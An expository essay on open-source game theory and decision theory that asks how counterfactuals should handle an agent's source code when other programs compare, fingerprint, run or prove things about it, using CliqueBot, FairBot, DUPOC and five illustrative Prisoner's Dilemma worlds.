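# When other programs read an agent's source code: what should a counterfactual change?

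## Source text, result and the question of what to change

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. Game theory studies several agents whose payoffs depend on one another's choices. Both fields usually treat an agent as something that picks an action, with little attention to how it picks. One line of work treats the agent as a computer program, which other programs can use in two ways. They can run it and use the action it outputs, and they can compare, search or analyse the text of its source code, whether or not they run it. Open-source game theory, named after software whose code anyone may inspect, studies games in which each player's program receives the other's code.

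To judge whether an agent chose well, we compare what it got with what it would have got by acting otherwise. Philosophers call a supposition about something that did not happen a counterfactual. If other programs only run the agent, the counterfactual is fairly easy to build, because we can just suppose that the agent outputs a different action. If they also have its code, it is less clear what to suppose. The code determines the action, so an agent that acted otherwise would presumably have had different code, and a program that inspects code might have responded to the difference. Or perhaps we should suppose that only the action changes. The choice matters because in some very simple games it determines whether the counterfactual favours cooperation or defection.

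### Programs, calls and payoffs

Here is about the shortest agent one can write, in the programming language Python:

```
def agent():
    return "C"
```

These two lines are the agent's *source text*, the string of characters its author wrote. Its *result* is what it returns when someone runs it, here the letter C. The agent takes no input and makes no random choices, so every run gives the same result. A program like this one, which only returns one fixed action, is a *constant program*. Writing the C in single quotation marks would change the text but not the result. Changing the result, however, requires changing the text, since each text has only one result.

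The letter stands for "cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. The table gives the agent's payoffs, which come from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) and apply to all the examples below.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
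| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the opponent does, the agent gets one more by defecting. Yet two defectors get 1 each, and two cooperators get 2 each.

The last ingredient is the agent's surroundings. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, suggested treating these as a program too, a larger one that runs the agent as a subroutine. A *world program* in this sense computes the agent's payoff. Suppose that the agent plays against a second run of itself:

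```
def world():
    return payoff(agent(), agent())
```

The function `payoff` looks up two moves in the table, the agent's first and the opponent's second. Each `agent()` is a *call*, which the computer replaces with the result of running the agent. With the agent above, both calls give C, so the world program returns 2.

### Why another result is a contradiction

Supposing that this agent had returned D contradicts its source text, which, together with the rules of Python, implies that it returns C. Anyone who keeps the text and adds the supposition must therefore say that C and D are the same letter. By contrast, supposing that it had rained yesterday, when it hadn't, contradicts nothing in the laws of weather. Soares and Fallenstein describe the difficulty as constructing a situation in which a deterministic part of the world "does something it doesn't".

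The problem is practical as well as verbal, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. If an agent's code provably never returns D, then assuming that it does return D lets us prove that its payoff is 3, 0 or a million. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns Low, where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. Suppose someone ranks the actions by what she can prove about them. She can prove that the program never returns Medium, so the statement "if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3" is vacuously true. She may then recommend Medium as the best action, although High yields more.

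Probabilities do not obviously help. The usual way to evaluate an action is to ask how likely each outcome is given that the agent takes it, which means dividing by the probability that the agent takes it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that for an action the agent certainly won't take, this means dividing zero by zero. Some uncertainty about what the agent will do avoids the division by zero but can still give an unhelpful answer. In their example, an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. "Given that it turns right" then means "given that its circuits are damaged", so the calculation doesn't show what would happen if the agent turned right with its circuits intact.

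So a consistent supposition has to change something. One can replace the agent's program with another, such as one whose text ends in `return "D"`. Or one can replace a call with a hard-coded action, so that the payoff no longer depends on what the agent's text returns.

### Putting an action in place of the calls

Demski and Garrabrant observe that people solve decision problems on paper by plugging in one agent after another, which requires having already divided the world into the agent and everything else. They regard making that division as most of the work of solving the problem. The division is easy when the world program refers to the agent only by calling it, because the calls mark where another agent can be plugged in.

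For the game against a second run, writing C at both calls gives `payoff("C", "C")`, which is 2, and writing D at both gives `payoff("D", "D")`, which is 1, so cooperation is better. No contradiction arises, because the calculation involves no assumption about the agent's text and no longer includes the agent at all.

The method of substitution fills in the same action at every call, in line with Soares and Fallenstein's objection to causal decision theory. That theory, the standard one in academia, counts only what an action causes. It would replace only the first call, because the agent controls only its own move. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p* whatever the agent does, the agent can expect 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it should defect. Soares and Fallenstein object that this reasoning compares situations that cannot occur, in which one run of a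 program cooperates and another run of the same program defects. This dispute is separate from the one about source text and arises even where no program reads any code.

The question of how far such a simple method can go came up in 2010 on the forum LessWrong, under the post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010). The post describes a more elaborate agent that searches for proofs about what follows from each of its possible results. Its example is Newcomb's Problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars into a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand. Slepnev's world program has one call for the prediction and another for the choice. It returns 1,000,000 when both calls give "take one box" and 1,000 when both give "take both".

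In the discussion, Slepnev remarked that most proofs of this sort do not need to look inside the agent and only have to find where the world program calls it. A commenter asked what the proofs were then good for, since one could replace all the calls with a constant, run the program, and choose the constant that gives the highest value. "Admittedly, not much", Slepnev answered. He added that the proof search would have an advantage if the world program also called a second program, under another name, that provably returned the same value as the agent, because his agent would notice the connection. But his aim was to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider actions that it will not take.

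The commenter asked because he or she had hoped for applications to game theory, and so had in mind worlds that depend on the agent's source. Elsewhere in the thread, someone proposed a method similar to substitution, in which you write one constant program for each action, run the world with each of them, and pick the best. Slepnev agreed that this works if the world program depends only on what the agent returns. But he wrote that "all bets are off" if the world program inspects the agent's source or measures how long the agent takes, because such a world can single out any particular program and penalise it.

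### Adding one quotation

Very little code is enough to produce a world of the kind that the commenter had in mind. Let the opponent be a program that never runs the agent and only looks at its text:

```
def reader(text):
    if text == ON_FILE:
        return "C"
    return "D"

def world():
    return payoff(agent(), reader(source(agent)))
```

Here `source(agent)` stands for the agent's source text, and `ON_FILE` is a stored copy of the two-line agent from the beginning. The expression `source(agent)` is a *quotation* because it provides the text as data instead of running it. A *reader* is any program in the world program that takes the agent's text as input. This reader compares the text character by character. Others may analyse what the text does, or use a *fingerprint*, a short code computed from a text that in practice changes if any character changes.

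The agent's payoff now depends on two things, its action and its text:

| | Reader receives the text on file | Reader receives any other text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

In fact the agent cooperates, the reader recognises the text, and the payoff is 2. To find what the payoff would have been if the agent had defected, the method of substitution replaces the call with D. It has no rule for the quotation, because until now there was no quotation to handle.

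If we change the action but leave the quotation alone, the reader still receives the familiar text and cooperates, so the payoff is 3 and the agent should have defected. This answer has some support, since the question was about the action and the reader never runs the agent. The objection is that no program can earn 3 in this world, because the only text the reader accepts belongs to a program that cooperates.

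Suppose instead that one replaces the quotation as well, with the text of some program that returns D. The reader does not recognise the text and defects, so the payoff is 1 and the agent was right to cooperate. An actual program can earn that payoff. But the action and the text have both changed, and it is hard to attribute the loss to the action, because a cooperating program with an unfamiliar text would have done even worse, receiving 0. One must also choose which text to use, since countless programs return D and another reader might not treat them all alike, as this one does.

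CliqueBot, a program well known in game theory, works much like this reader. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard framework, in which each player submits a program and each program runs with the other's program as its input. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. The pair of CliqueBots is therefore a *program equilibrium*, a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one.

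In this framework, Duclaux and colleagues use the same letter for an action and for the constant program that returns it, which they acknowledge is an abuse of notation. This is harmless for most purposes, but it can hide differences in payoff that come entirely from a program's text. Against CliqueBot, the constant program "return C" cooperates and gets 0, while another copy of CliqueBot also cooperates but gets 2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that CliqueBot and even a slightly different version of it, perhaps written in another community, would defect on each other.

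Quotations have been in this literature from the start, including in Dai's first example, Counterfactual Mugging. The agent begins with $100 and someone tosses a coin. On heads, the world program calls the agent to find out whether it hands over the $100. On tails, the program passes the agent itself to a predictor and adds $10,000 if the predictor outputs that the agent would have paid on heads. Substituting the action only at the call changes only the heads branch, where paying loses $100, an average loss of $50 over both branches. If the prediction changes along with the action, paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average and refusing leaves it with $100. Dai recommends paying, assuming that the choice to pay makes the matching prediction sufficiently more likely, but he does not specify how the predictor works.

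There are four ways to rewrite a world program when one supposes that the agent acted otherwise, or was otherwise, and a fifth procedure that rewrites nothing:

- *Call-only rewriting* puts the supposed action in place of each direct call to the agent and leaves everything else, quotations included, as it is.
- *Result-everywhere rewriting* supposes a different result wherever the agent's function is computed, even inside a reader or under another name, and keeps the text fixed.
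- *Full rewriting* replaces the agent's text and its result together by those of another program.
- *Text-only rewriting* changes the text that readers receive, while the agent goes on acting as it did.
- *Deduction without rewriting* leaves the world program untouched, assumes the statement "the agent returns D" (or whichever action is in question), and derives what follows.

Call-only and result-everywhere rewriting give the same result for the reader above, which compares characters without computing what the agent does. They give different results when the opponent runs the quoted text. Call-only rewriting puts D only at the direct call, so the opponent's own run of the text still yields C, and the agent gets 3. Result-everywhere rewriting puts D wherever anything computes the agent's function, so the opponent also defects, and the agent gets 1.

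## How one program can use another's text

How a quotation affects the agent's payoff depends on how the reader uses the text. The simplest readers compare it with a stored text. Others run it to see what it returns, or search for a proof of what it would return. Game theorists turned to these other methods largely because comparison treats two programs as different if their text differs, even if they always act alike.

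### Comparing texts

CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, goes back to the 1980s. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) wanted to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's argument that two rational players who know they are alike will reason their way to the same move. Rapoport concluded that a player who cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too. Howard replaced the players with programs and imagined a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's program as data. He took the idea from K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players who wear their own code numbers on their foreheads.

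Howard's program MIRROR is CliqueBot under an earlier name. Howard used the same payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 that Soares and Fallenstein later used. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another once. Each defector gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 points in each of its four games against other MIRRORs and 1 point in each of its five games against defectors, for a total of 13.

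Just before his paper went to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, also finds the program in Ariel Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998). The idea became widely known through Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. He proved that comparing texts can support mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and, in other games too, any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could limit that player to. The name CliqueBot comes from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

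### How a program can contain its own text

CliqueBot needs a copy of its own text to compare with the opponent's. It can't include the whole text as a quotation, because the quotation would have to contain itself, and so on without end.

Howard's solution was to write the program in two parts, instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the opponent's program consists of the quoted words followed by the same words in quotation marks. Only the program's own text fits that description. The quotation doesn't have to contain itself because the program uses it twice, once for each part of the text.

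Howard gave this algorithm in English and also as a BASIC program of 37 lines. In Python, three lines are enough:

```
def cliquebot(text):
    t = 'def cliquebot(text):\n    t = %r\n    return "C" if text == t %% t else "D"'
    return "C" if text == t % t else "D"
```

Here `t` is a template of the whole program, with `%r` marking a gap. The expression `t % t` fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The result is the program's exact text, which the last line compares with the opponent's.

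Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such self-reference is possible even in languages without convenient string functions. Many authors skip the construction and assume that every program can read its own text as well as its opponent's. Oesterheld notes that his results hold either way.

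### Loosening the comparison

Howard noted that a few extra spaces are enough to make two versions of the program defect against each other. He suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could differ in everything else and still cooperate. The stored text need not be the program's own, and Howard also observed that one could write two programs that recognise each other but not themselves.

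A program can also store a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues consider this brittle, because someone has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000), replaced the list with a general rule. He proved that a program can recognise a class of similar programs as its kin if a mechanical procedure can decide which programs count as similar. For example, the rule could count programs as similar when their texts differ only in spacing.

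No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. A program therefore cannot always apply the most desirable rule, "cooperate with any program that behaves as I do". In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) consider a version of CliqueBot that compares the programs' meaning instead of their text, but set it aside as unrealistic. They work instead with programs in the form of simple decision trees, whose conditions refer to what the other players do. A program reading others written in an ordinary programming language has to use an incomplete test of behaviour.

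### Checking a fingerprint

A program that only needs to tell one text from all others can store the text's fingerprint, computed by a hash function, instead of the text itself. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. There are more texts than fingerprints, so some texts must share a fingerprint, but for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two that do.

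In practice, a fingerprint check gives the same answer as an exact comparison. A recognised fingerprint identifies the program but does not show what it does. That information is available only if the reader's author stored it along with the fingerprint or if the reader also examines the program's text.

### Running the text

The most direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it, and Howard considered this approach before he turned to MIRROR. A program could read its opponent's text, simulate what the opponent does when it receives the program's own text, and then choose its best move. But if the opponent works the same way, each program keeps simulating the other without end, and neither returns a move.

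One solution is to give one program more computing power. Howard imagined a program on a computer fast enough to always work out a slower opponent's move, which the program then copies. He called this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT and noted that the slower program in effect faces Newcomb's Problem, because the faster program's move depends on a correct prediction of the slower one's. Such a fast program could simulate its opponent for up to N steps and defect if the opponent has not finished by then. For every such program, there could be another with a larger N that predicts it, so none of them can predict all the others.

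Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way for two programs of equal power to simulate each other. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε (the Greek letter epsilon), and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its action:

```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent_text):
    if random() < EPSILON:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent_text, MY_TEXT)
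```

Here `MY_TEXT` is the program's own text, and `run` executes the opponent's text with `MY_TEXT` as its input.

Suppose that two such programs, A and B, play each other and that ε is 0.1. A has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs B, and this run of B either cooperates at once or runs A again, and so on. Each run has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, so the chain has ten runs on average, and only about one chain in 200 has more than fifty. The last run returns C, and each earlier run copies the result of the run it started, so A returns C. B also returns C by the same reasoning, so the two programs always cooperate.

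Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded FairBot also defects, except in the one case in ten when it cooperates without checking. With the payoffs used here, a program that always defects gets 1 + 2ε on average and a program that cooperates gets 2, so an opponent gains from exploiting these exceptions only if ε is above one half. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

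*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* emphasises that programs that work by simulation treat two opponents alike if they act alike. Renaming a variable in an opponent's source code therefore makes no difference. These programs can also deal with an opponent that nobody knows how to analyse, such as a large neural network, because they only need to run it.

The drawback is computing time, especially with more than two players. With three players, if each run stops at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the other players, it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below one half, so the number of runs can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* addresses this by having all the programs use one shared sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines the number of levels of simulation, and each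 simulated program receives a shortened version of it, which puts that program closer to the last level.

### Searching for a proof

A programmer can also work out what a program returns without running it. If the program ends in `return "C"` and has no other way out, the programmer can conclude that it returns C, however long the earlier calculations take. FairBot automates this kind of reasoning. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues published FairBot in 2014, but the idea came from an unpublished draft by Slepnev. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express statements about programs.

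In this form FairBot is not quite a program, since no computer can go through infinitely many proofs and then report that none of them worked. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, therefore give it a budget. Their DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", considers only proofs of at most k characters:

```
def dupoc(opponent_text):
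    if proof_search(K, opponent_text, "opponent returns C against dupoc"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The function `proof_search` checks each string of up to K characters, in alphabetical order, to see whether it is a valid proof of the statement.

Even an obvious fact can have a proof too long for a small budget. Critch and colleagues give the example of searching for a proof that an opponent defects, when the opponent's program just returns D. No such proof fits into ten characters, so a search with k = 10 fails. With k equal to a billion, or around 200,000 pages, it succeeds. For the same reason, DUPOC(10) defects even against a program that just returns C. But DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, provided that its proof system proves only true statements.

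When DUPOC plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Each program cooperates only if it proves that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail, much as two programs that simulate each other never finish. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

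Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains this. Suppose one can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true" from a given set of axioms. Then, by the theorem, one can also prove P from those axioms.

Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. To apply Löb's theorem, one only has to prove that if P has a proof, then both programs cooperate, and this follows from the two texts. A proof of P yields a proof that A cooperates, which B is searching for, and a proof that B cooperates, which A is searching for. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs return C. By the theorem, P has a proof, so the programs find it and cooperate.

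This may seem like getting something for nothing, so it is worth seeing how the proof of P comes about. Critch and colleagues outline the standard argument in words. Leaving the budget aside, it runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence S that reads: "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate." A sentence can refer to itself by much the same method that lets a program contain its own text.
2. Suppose that S has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so one can also prove that S has a proof. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate. So if S has a proof, then P has a proof.
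3. If P has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, as their texts show. Together with step 2, this means that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is just what S states, so we have now proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, it follows from S that both programs cooperate. The four steps together make up a proof of P.

The argument relies only on what the programs would do if they found a certain proof, and does not assume that they cooperate. Neither program's search has to reproduce the other's, so this approach avoids the endless regress that arises when programs simulate each other.

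When the proof search has a budget, the proof of P also has to be short enough for the programs to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate for every k above some threshold. A high k helps because it allows much longer proofs while adding only a few digits to the programs' texts.

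The argument leads to whichever action a proof triggers, which need not be cooperation. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD(k), which cooperates *unless* it proves that the opponent defects. For large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect on each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than DUPOC. If there were a proof that both defect, both would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

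A program can also base its move on a proof about what its opponent would do against a program that isn't in the game. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, although it could safely defect and get 3. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also looks for a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

It is unclear how practical this is. Searching for a proof by trying strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't depend on the search order, and that a program that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DUPOCs with a cleverer search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but list this as an open problem. For an opponent such as a large neural network,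 there may be no proof that any search could find in a reasonable time.

### What each kind of reader responds to

The methods differ in which changes to a text can alter the reader's move:

| Change to the text | Comparison or fingerprint | Running the text | Proof search within k characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A renamed variable | The text no longer matches | No effect | No effect if the proof still fits |
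| Much more convoluted code with the same result | The text no longer matches | No effect if the reader has time to finish | The search may fail |
| A different result | The text no longer matches | The reader obtains the new result | The search finds no proof of the old result |

Comparing the text does not distinguish between the three rows. Running it detects only the last row, at least if the reader has unlimited time. With a limit such as Howard's N steps, the reader also responds to how quickly the program finishes, although speed is not part of the result.

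Like simulation, proof search ignores the wording of the code as such. According to Barasz and colleagues, FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. But an opponent's behaviour counts only if the program reading its code can prove it. Critch and colleagues describe DUPOC as rewarding "legible" cooperation, which is easy to verify. A program that relies on proof search can therefore defect against an opponent that cooperates, if the opponent's code is too tangled.

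Programs can cooperate even if they use each other's source code in different ways. Oesterheld showed this for the ε-grounded FairBot, which runs its opponent, and DUPOC, which looks for proofs. DUPOC can prove that the ε-grounded FairBot will cooperate if DUPOC does, because FairBot either cooperates outright or copies what DUPOC returns. Löb's theorem then leads to mutual cooperation, much as it does for two DUPOCs. CliqueBot doesn't reach mutual cooperation with either program, because neither is an exact copy of it.

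### Five test worlds

The following five worlds are invented illustrations. Each contains one call to the agent and one quotation of its text, and they differ in what happens to the quotation. The agent takes no input. For brevity, its text omits the opening line `def agent():`, so `return 1` counts as a complete program.

World 1 involves no opponent and pays the agent directly:

```
def world_1():
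    total = 0
    if source(agent) == "return 1":
        total = total + 10
    if agent() == 2:
        total = total + 1
    return total
```

The world program pays 10 if the agent's text is exactly the eight characters `return 1`, and it pays 1 if the agent returns 2. No program can earn both amounts, because a program with that text returns 1. This agent's text is longer, perhaps because it includes a calculation for choosing between the two numbers, so the agent does not receive the 10. A program that returns 1 but has an extra space in its text wouldn't receive it either.

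The other four worlds are Prisoner's Dilemmas with the payoffs from the first table. In each of them the agent plays against a different reader:

```
def reader_2(text):
    return run(text)

def reader_3(text):
    if fingerprint(text) == AGENT_PRINT:
        return run(text)
    return "D"

def reader_4(text):
    if fingerprint(text) in APPROVED:
        return "C"
    return "D"

def reader_5(text):
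    if proof_search(K, text, "this program returns C"):
        return "C"
    return "D"

def world(reader):
    return payoff(agent(), reader(source(agent)))
```

World 2 is `world(reader_2)`, World 3 is `world(reader_3)`, and so on. Under these definitions, the agent's text may return either C or D, but the agent never examines the reader, so running the agent cannot start a regress.

In World 2 the reader runs the quoted text and copies the action, as Howard's TAT-FOR-TAT does. The computer executes the agent's code twice, once at the call and once inside the reader. The reader would treat any other text the same way.

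In World 3, the reader first checks the text's fingerprint against `AGENT_PRINT`, the fingerprint of the agent's actual text, which the reader's author has stored in the reader. If the two match, the reader runs the text and copies the action, as in World 2. Otherwise, it defects without running the text. The reader would therefore defect against a version of the agent with a renamed variable, even if that version cooperates.

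World 4 also uses fingerprints, but its reader never runs the text. `APPROVED` is a fixed list of fingerprints that includes the agent's. The list doesn't record how the programs act, so the reader cooperates with any text whose fingerprint is on it, whether that text returns C or D, and defects against any other.

The reader in World 5 works like DUPOC. It cooperates if it finds a proof, at most K characters long, that the text returns C. Unless K is very small, the constant program `return "C"` passes this test. A longer program that also returns C may fail because its shortest proof is longer than K characters, and the reader then defects against a program that cooperates. If the proof system proves only true statements, the reader always defects against a text that returns D.

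## View one: change the result, keep the text

An agent's source text exists before the agent runs. While the agent is deciding whether to return C or D, its readers may already have copies of the text, and the agent can't change what they received. It can only determine the result. On this view, asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently means changing the result and keeping the text. Similarly, a person choosing lunch compares different meals without imagining that they had different parents.

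The text determines the result, but one can know a program's text without knowing what it returns. Even an agent that has read its own code doesn't know its result until it has finished deliberating.

### Replacing only the call

The simplest method of this kind is call-only rewriting, which changes only the direct call. In World 1, the reward is 10 for the exact text `return 1` and 1 for returning 2. The agent's text is longer than `return 1`, so it misses the 10 whatever we write at the call. Writing 1 gives a total of 0, and writing 2 gives 1. The agent should therefore return 2, and if it does, it receives 1.

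In World 4, the agent's fingerprint is on the reader's list, so writing C at the call gives 2 and writing D gives 3. The agent should therefore defect. This advice also works in practice, since a text on the list that returns D really does earn 3. (It would be another matter if someone had compiled the list by watching how programs behave.)

In Worlds 2 and 3 the reader runs the text, and call-only rewriting leads to the wrong choice. It changes the action at the call but not the reader's run, so the reader's move stays fixed, and defecting appears to earn one point more whatever that move is. But if the agent defects for this reason, its text returns D, the reader runs the text and also gets D, and the agent earns 1 instead of the 2 it would have earned by cooperating.

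Causal decision theory makes the same recommendation in these worlds, which each contain a single direct call. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give its formula for an agent that is part of its own environment. They write *a* for the action, *e* for what the agent observes afterwards, and *s* for a hidden state, which includes facts about the agent that the agent doesn't know:

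```
P(e | do(a)) = sum over s of P(e | s, a) * P(s)
```

The expression `do(a)` means that we set the action instead of observing it. The probability of each hidden state, `P(s)`, is the same whatever the agent does. In World 2, the result of the reader's run belongs to the hidden state, so the formula holds it fixed. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, treats the action as evidence about the hidden state and uses `P(s | a)` instead.

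Holding the reader fixed is correct in a related case. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent about to play against a copy of itself. If someone can edit the agent after the copying and before the game, they should make it defect, because the copy will keep running the old code. In World 2 there is no old code, because the call and the reader use the same text.

### Changing the output of the function

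The repair is to change the result wherever anything computes it. Yudkowsky (2010) argues for this in *Timeless Decision Theory* with an example about two calculators from the same factory, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose you have fully inspected both machines and trust them to work, but haven't done the multiplication yourself. A reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168.

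You might give each number a 50% chance of appearing on the Mongolian screen, and the same for the Neptunian one. You also expect the screens to agree, so you would not bet at any reasonable odds that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168. If the screens were independent, that outcome would have a 25% chance.

Yudkowsky represents the example as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. Arrows run from the factory to the state of each machine, and from each machine's state to its screen. These physical variables can't explain why you expect the screens to agree, since you already know the state of both machines and are still uncertain what the screens will show. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. He uses it to represent your uncertainty about the calculation, not to claim that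 an abstract number acts on the machines. In the graph, this uncertainty behaves much like uncertainty about a common cause.

He then treats decisions the same way. An agent represents its decision as the output of an abstract computation and asks what would follow if that output were different. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a shorter statement of the theory, advises choosing as though one controlled this output, "including the output of all other instantiations and simulations of that computation".

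Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed the idea further. A function in their sense is a mathematical rule that assigns an output to each input, whichever machine carries it out. They say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. Leaving out observations, their theory differs from causal decision theory in which variable it sets:

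```
causal:      choose the a that maximises E[V | do(ACT = a)]
functional:  choose the a that maximises E[V | do(F = a)]
```

`E[V | ...]` is the agent's expected payoff, `ACT` is its physical action, and `F` is the output of its decision function. Setting `ACT` changes only what the action causes, while setting `F` changes the action and everything else that depends on the function's output, such as an accurate prediction.

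In Newcomb's Problem, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If we set `F` to "take one box", the closed box has a 99% chance of containing the million, so the agent can expect $990,000. If we set `F` to "take both", that chance falls to 1%, and the agent can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, which is $11,000. Causal decision theory uses the same chance for both options, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead.

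Under result-everywhere rewriting, setting `F` to C in World 2 changes both the call and the reader's run to C, for a payoff of 2. Setting it to D changes both to D, for a payoff of 1, so the agent should cooperate.

A causal decision theorist can object that defecting still earns one point more whatever the reader does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument is circular. To compare the two actions "whatever the reader does", we must change the agent's action while holding the reader's run of the same function fixed. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, while the sum is still 7336. If we instead hold fixed the agreement between the two runs, switching from C to D lowers the payoff from 2 to 1. Each method of building counterfactuals has its own version of "better whatever happens", so Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge decision theories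 by what their followers earn. By this standard, result-everywhere rewriting wins in World 2.

The theory is contested. Many decision theorists think it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, reports that a philosophy journal rejected the paper and that the referee thinks its account is wrong.

### Where the text belongs in the graph

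The graphs in *Functional Decision Theory* contain a variable for the function's output but none for the agent's source text. The calculator example comes closer to covering the text, because it treats each machine's state as separate from the answer to the multiplication, and a program's text is part of the initial state of the machine that runs it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also takes the known initial conditions of the agent's computation as given before considering the output. Together, these examples suggest keeping the text fixed, although neither involves another program that reads it.

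A graph for the five worlds can start with the text. The text selects one of the functions a machine could compute, and this function has an output. One arrow leads from the output to the agent's action at the call, and another leads to any run of the text inside a reader. A separate arrow leads directly from the text to any reader that compares characters or computes a fingerprint. Result-everywhere rewriting sets the output and follows the arrows forward. It leaves the text unchanged, so comparisons and fingerprints stay the same.

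Yudkowsky and Soares draw a graph of this shape for another purpose, in discussing the smoking lesion problem. They imagine that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes a love of smoking and also gives people a 99% chance of a fatal cancer, compared with 1% for people without the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion determines which of two decision functions the agent runs, one for people who like smoking and one for people who don't, and the agent cannot tell which one it is running.

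Let *p* be the probability that the agent has the lesion. Suppose we change the output of the smoking-lover's function from "refrain" to "smoke". The agent's action changes if it has the lesion, but *p* does not change, because the lesion comes before the function in the graph. The risk of cancer therefore stays the same and the expected payoff rises by *p* × $1,000, so the agent should smoke.

The text in World 4 plays the same role as the lesion. It selects the agent's function, and the reader responds to the text directly, just as the cancer depends on the lesion and not on the decision to smoke. The agent should therefore defect for the same reason it should smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares do not make this comparison, and they call the lesion problem "badly confused", partly because it requires an agent that doesn't know its own desires. That objection doesn't apply to World 4, because the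 agent there can know its text perfectly well.

World 3 needs both arrows. The arrow from the text leads to the fingerprint check, which the agent passes whichever output we suppose. The reader then runs the text, so the arrow from the output applies. Setting the output to C gives 2 and setting it to D gives 1, as in World 2. In World 1, the only arrow to the comparison comes from the text, so the agent still misses the 10 and should return 2.

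The table compares the two methods by what an agent earns if it follows their advice:

| | Call-only rewriting | Result-everywhere rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Return 2, earn 1 | Return 2, earn 1 |
| World 2 | Defect, earn 1 | Cooperate, earn 2 |
| World 3 | Defect, earn 1 | Cooperate, earn 2 |
| World 4 | Defect, earn 3 | Defect, earn 3 |

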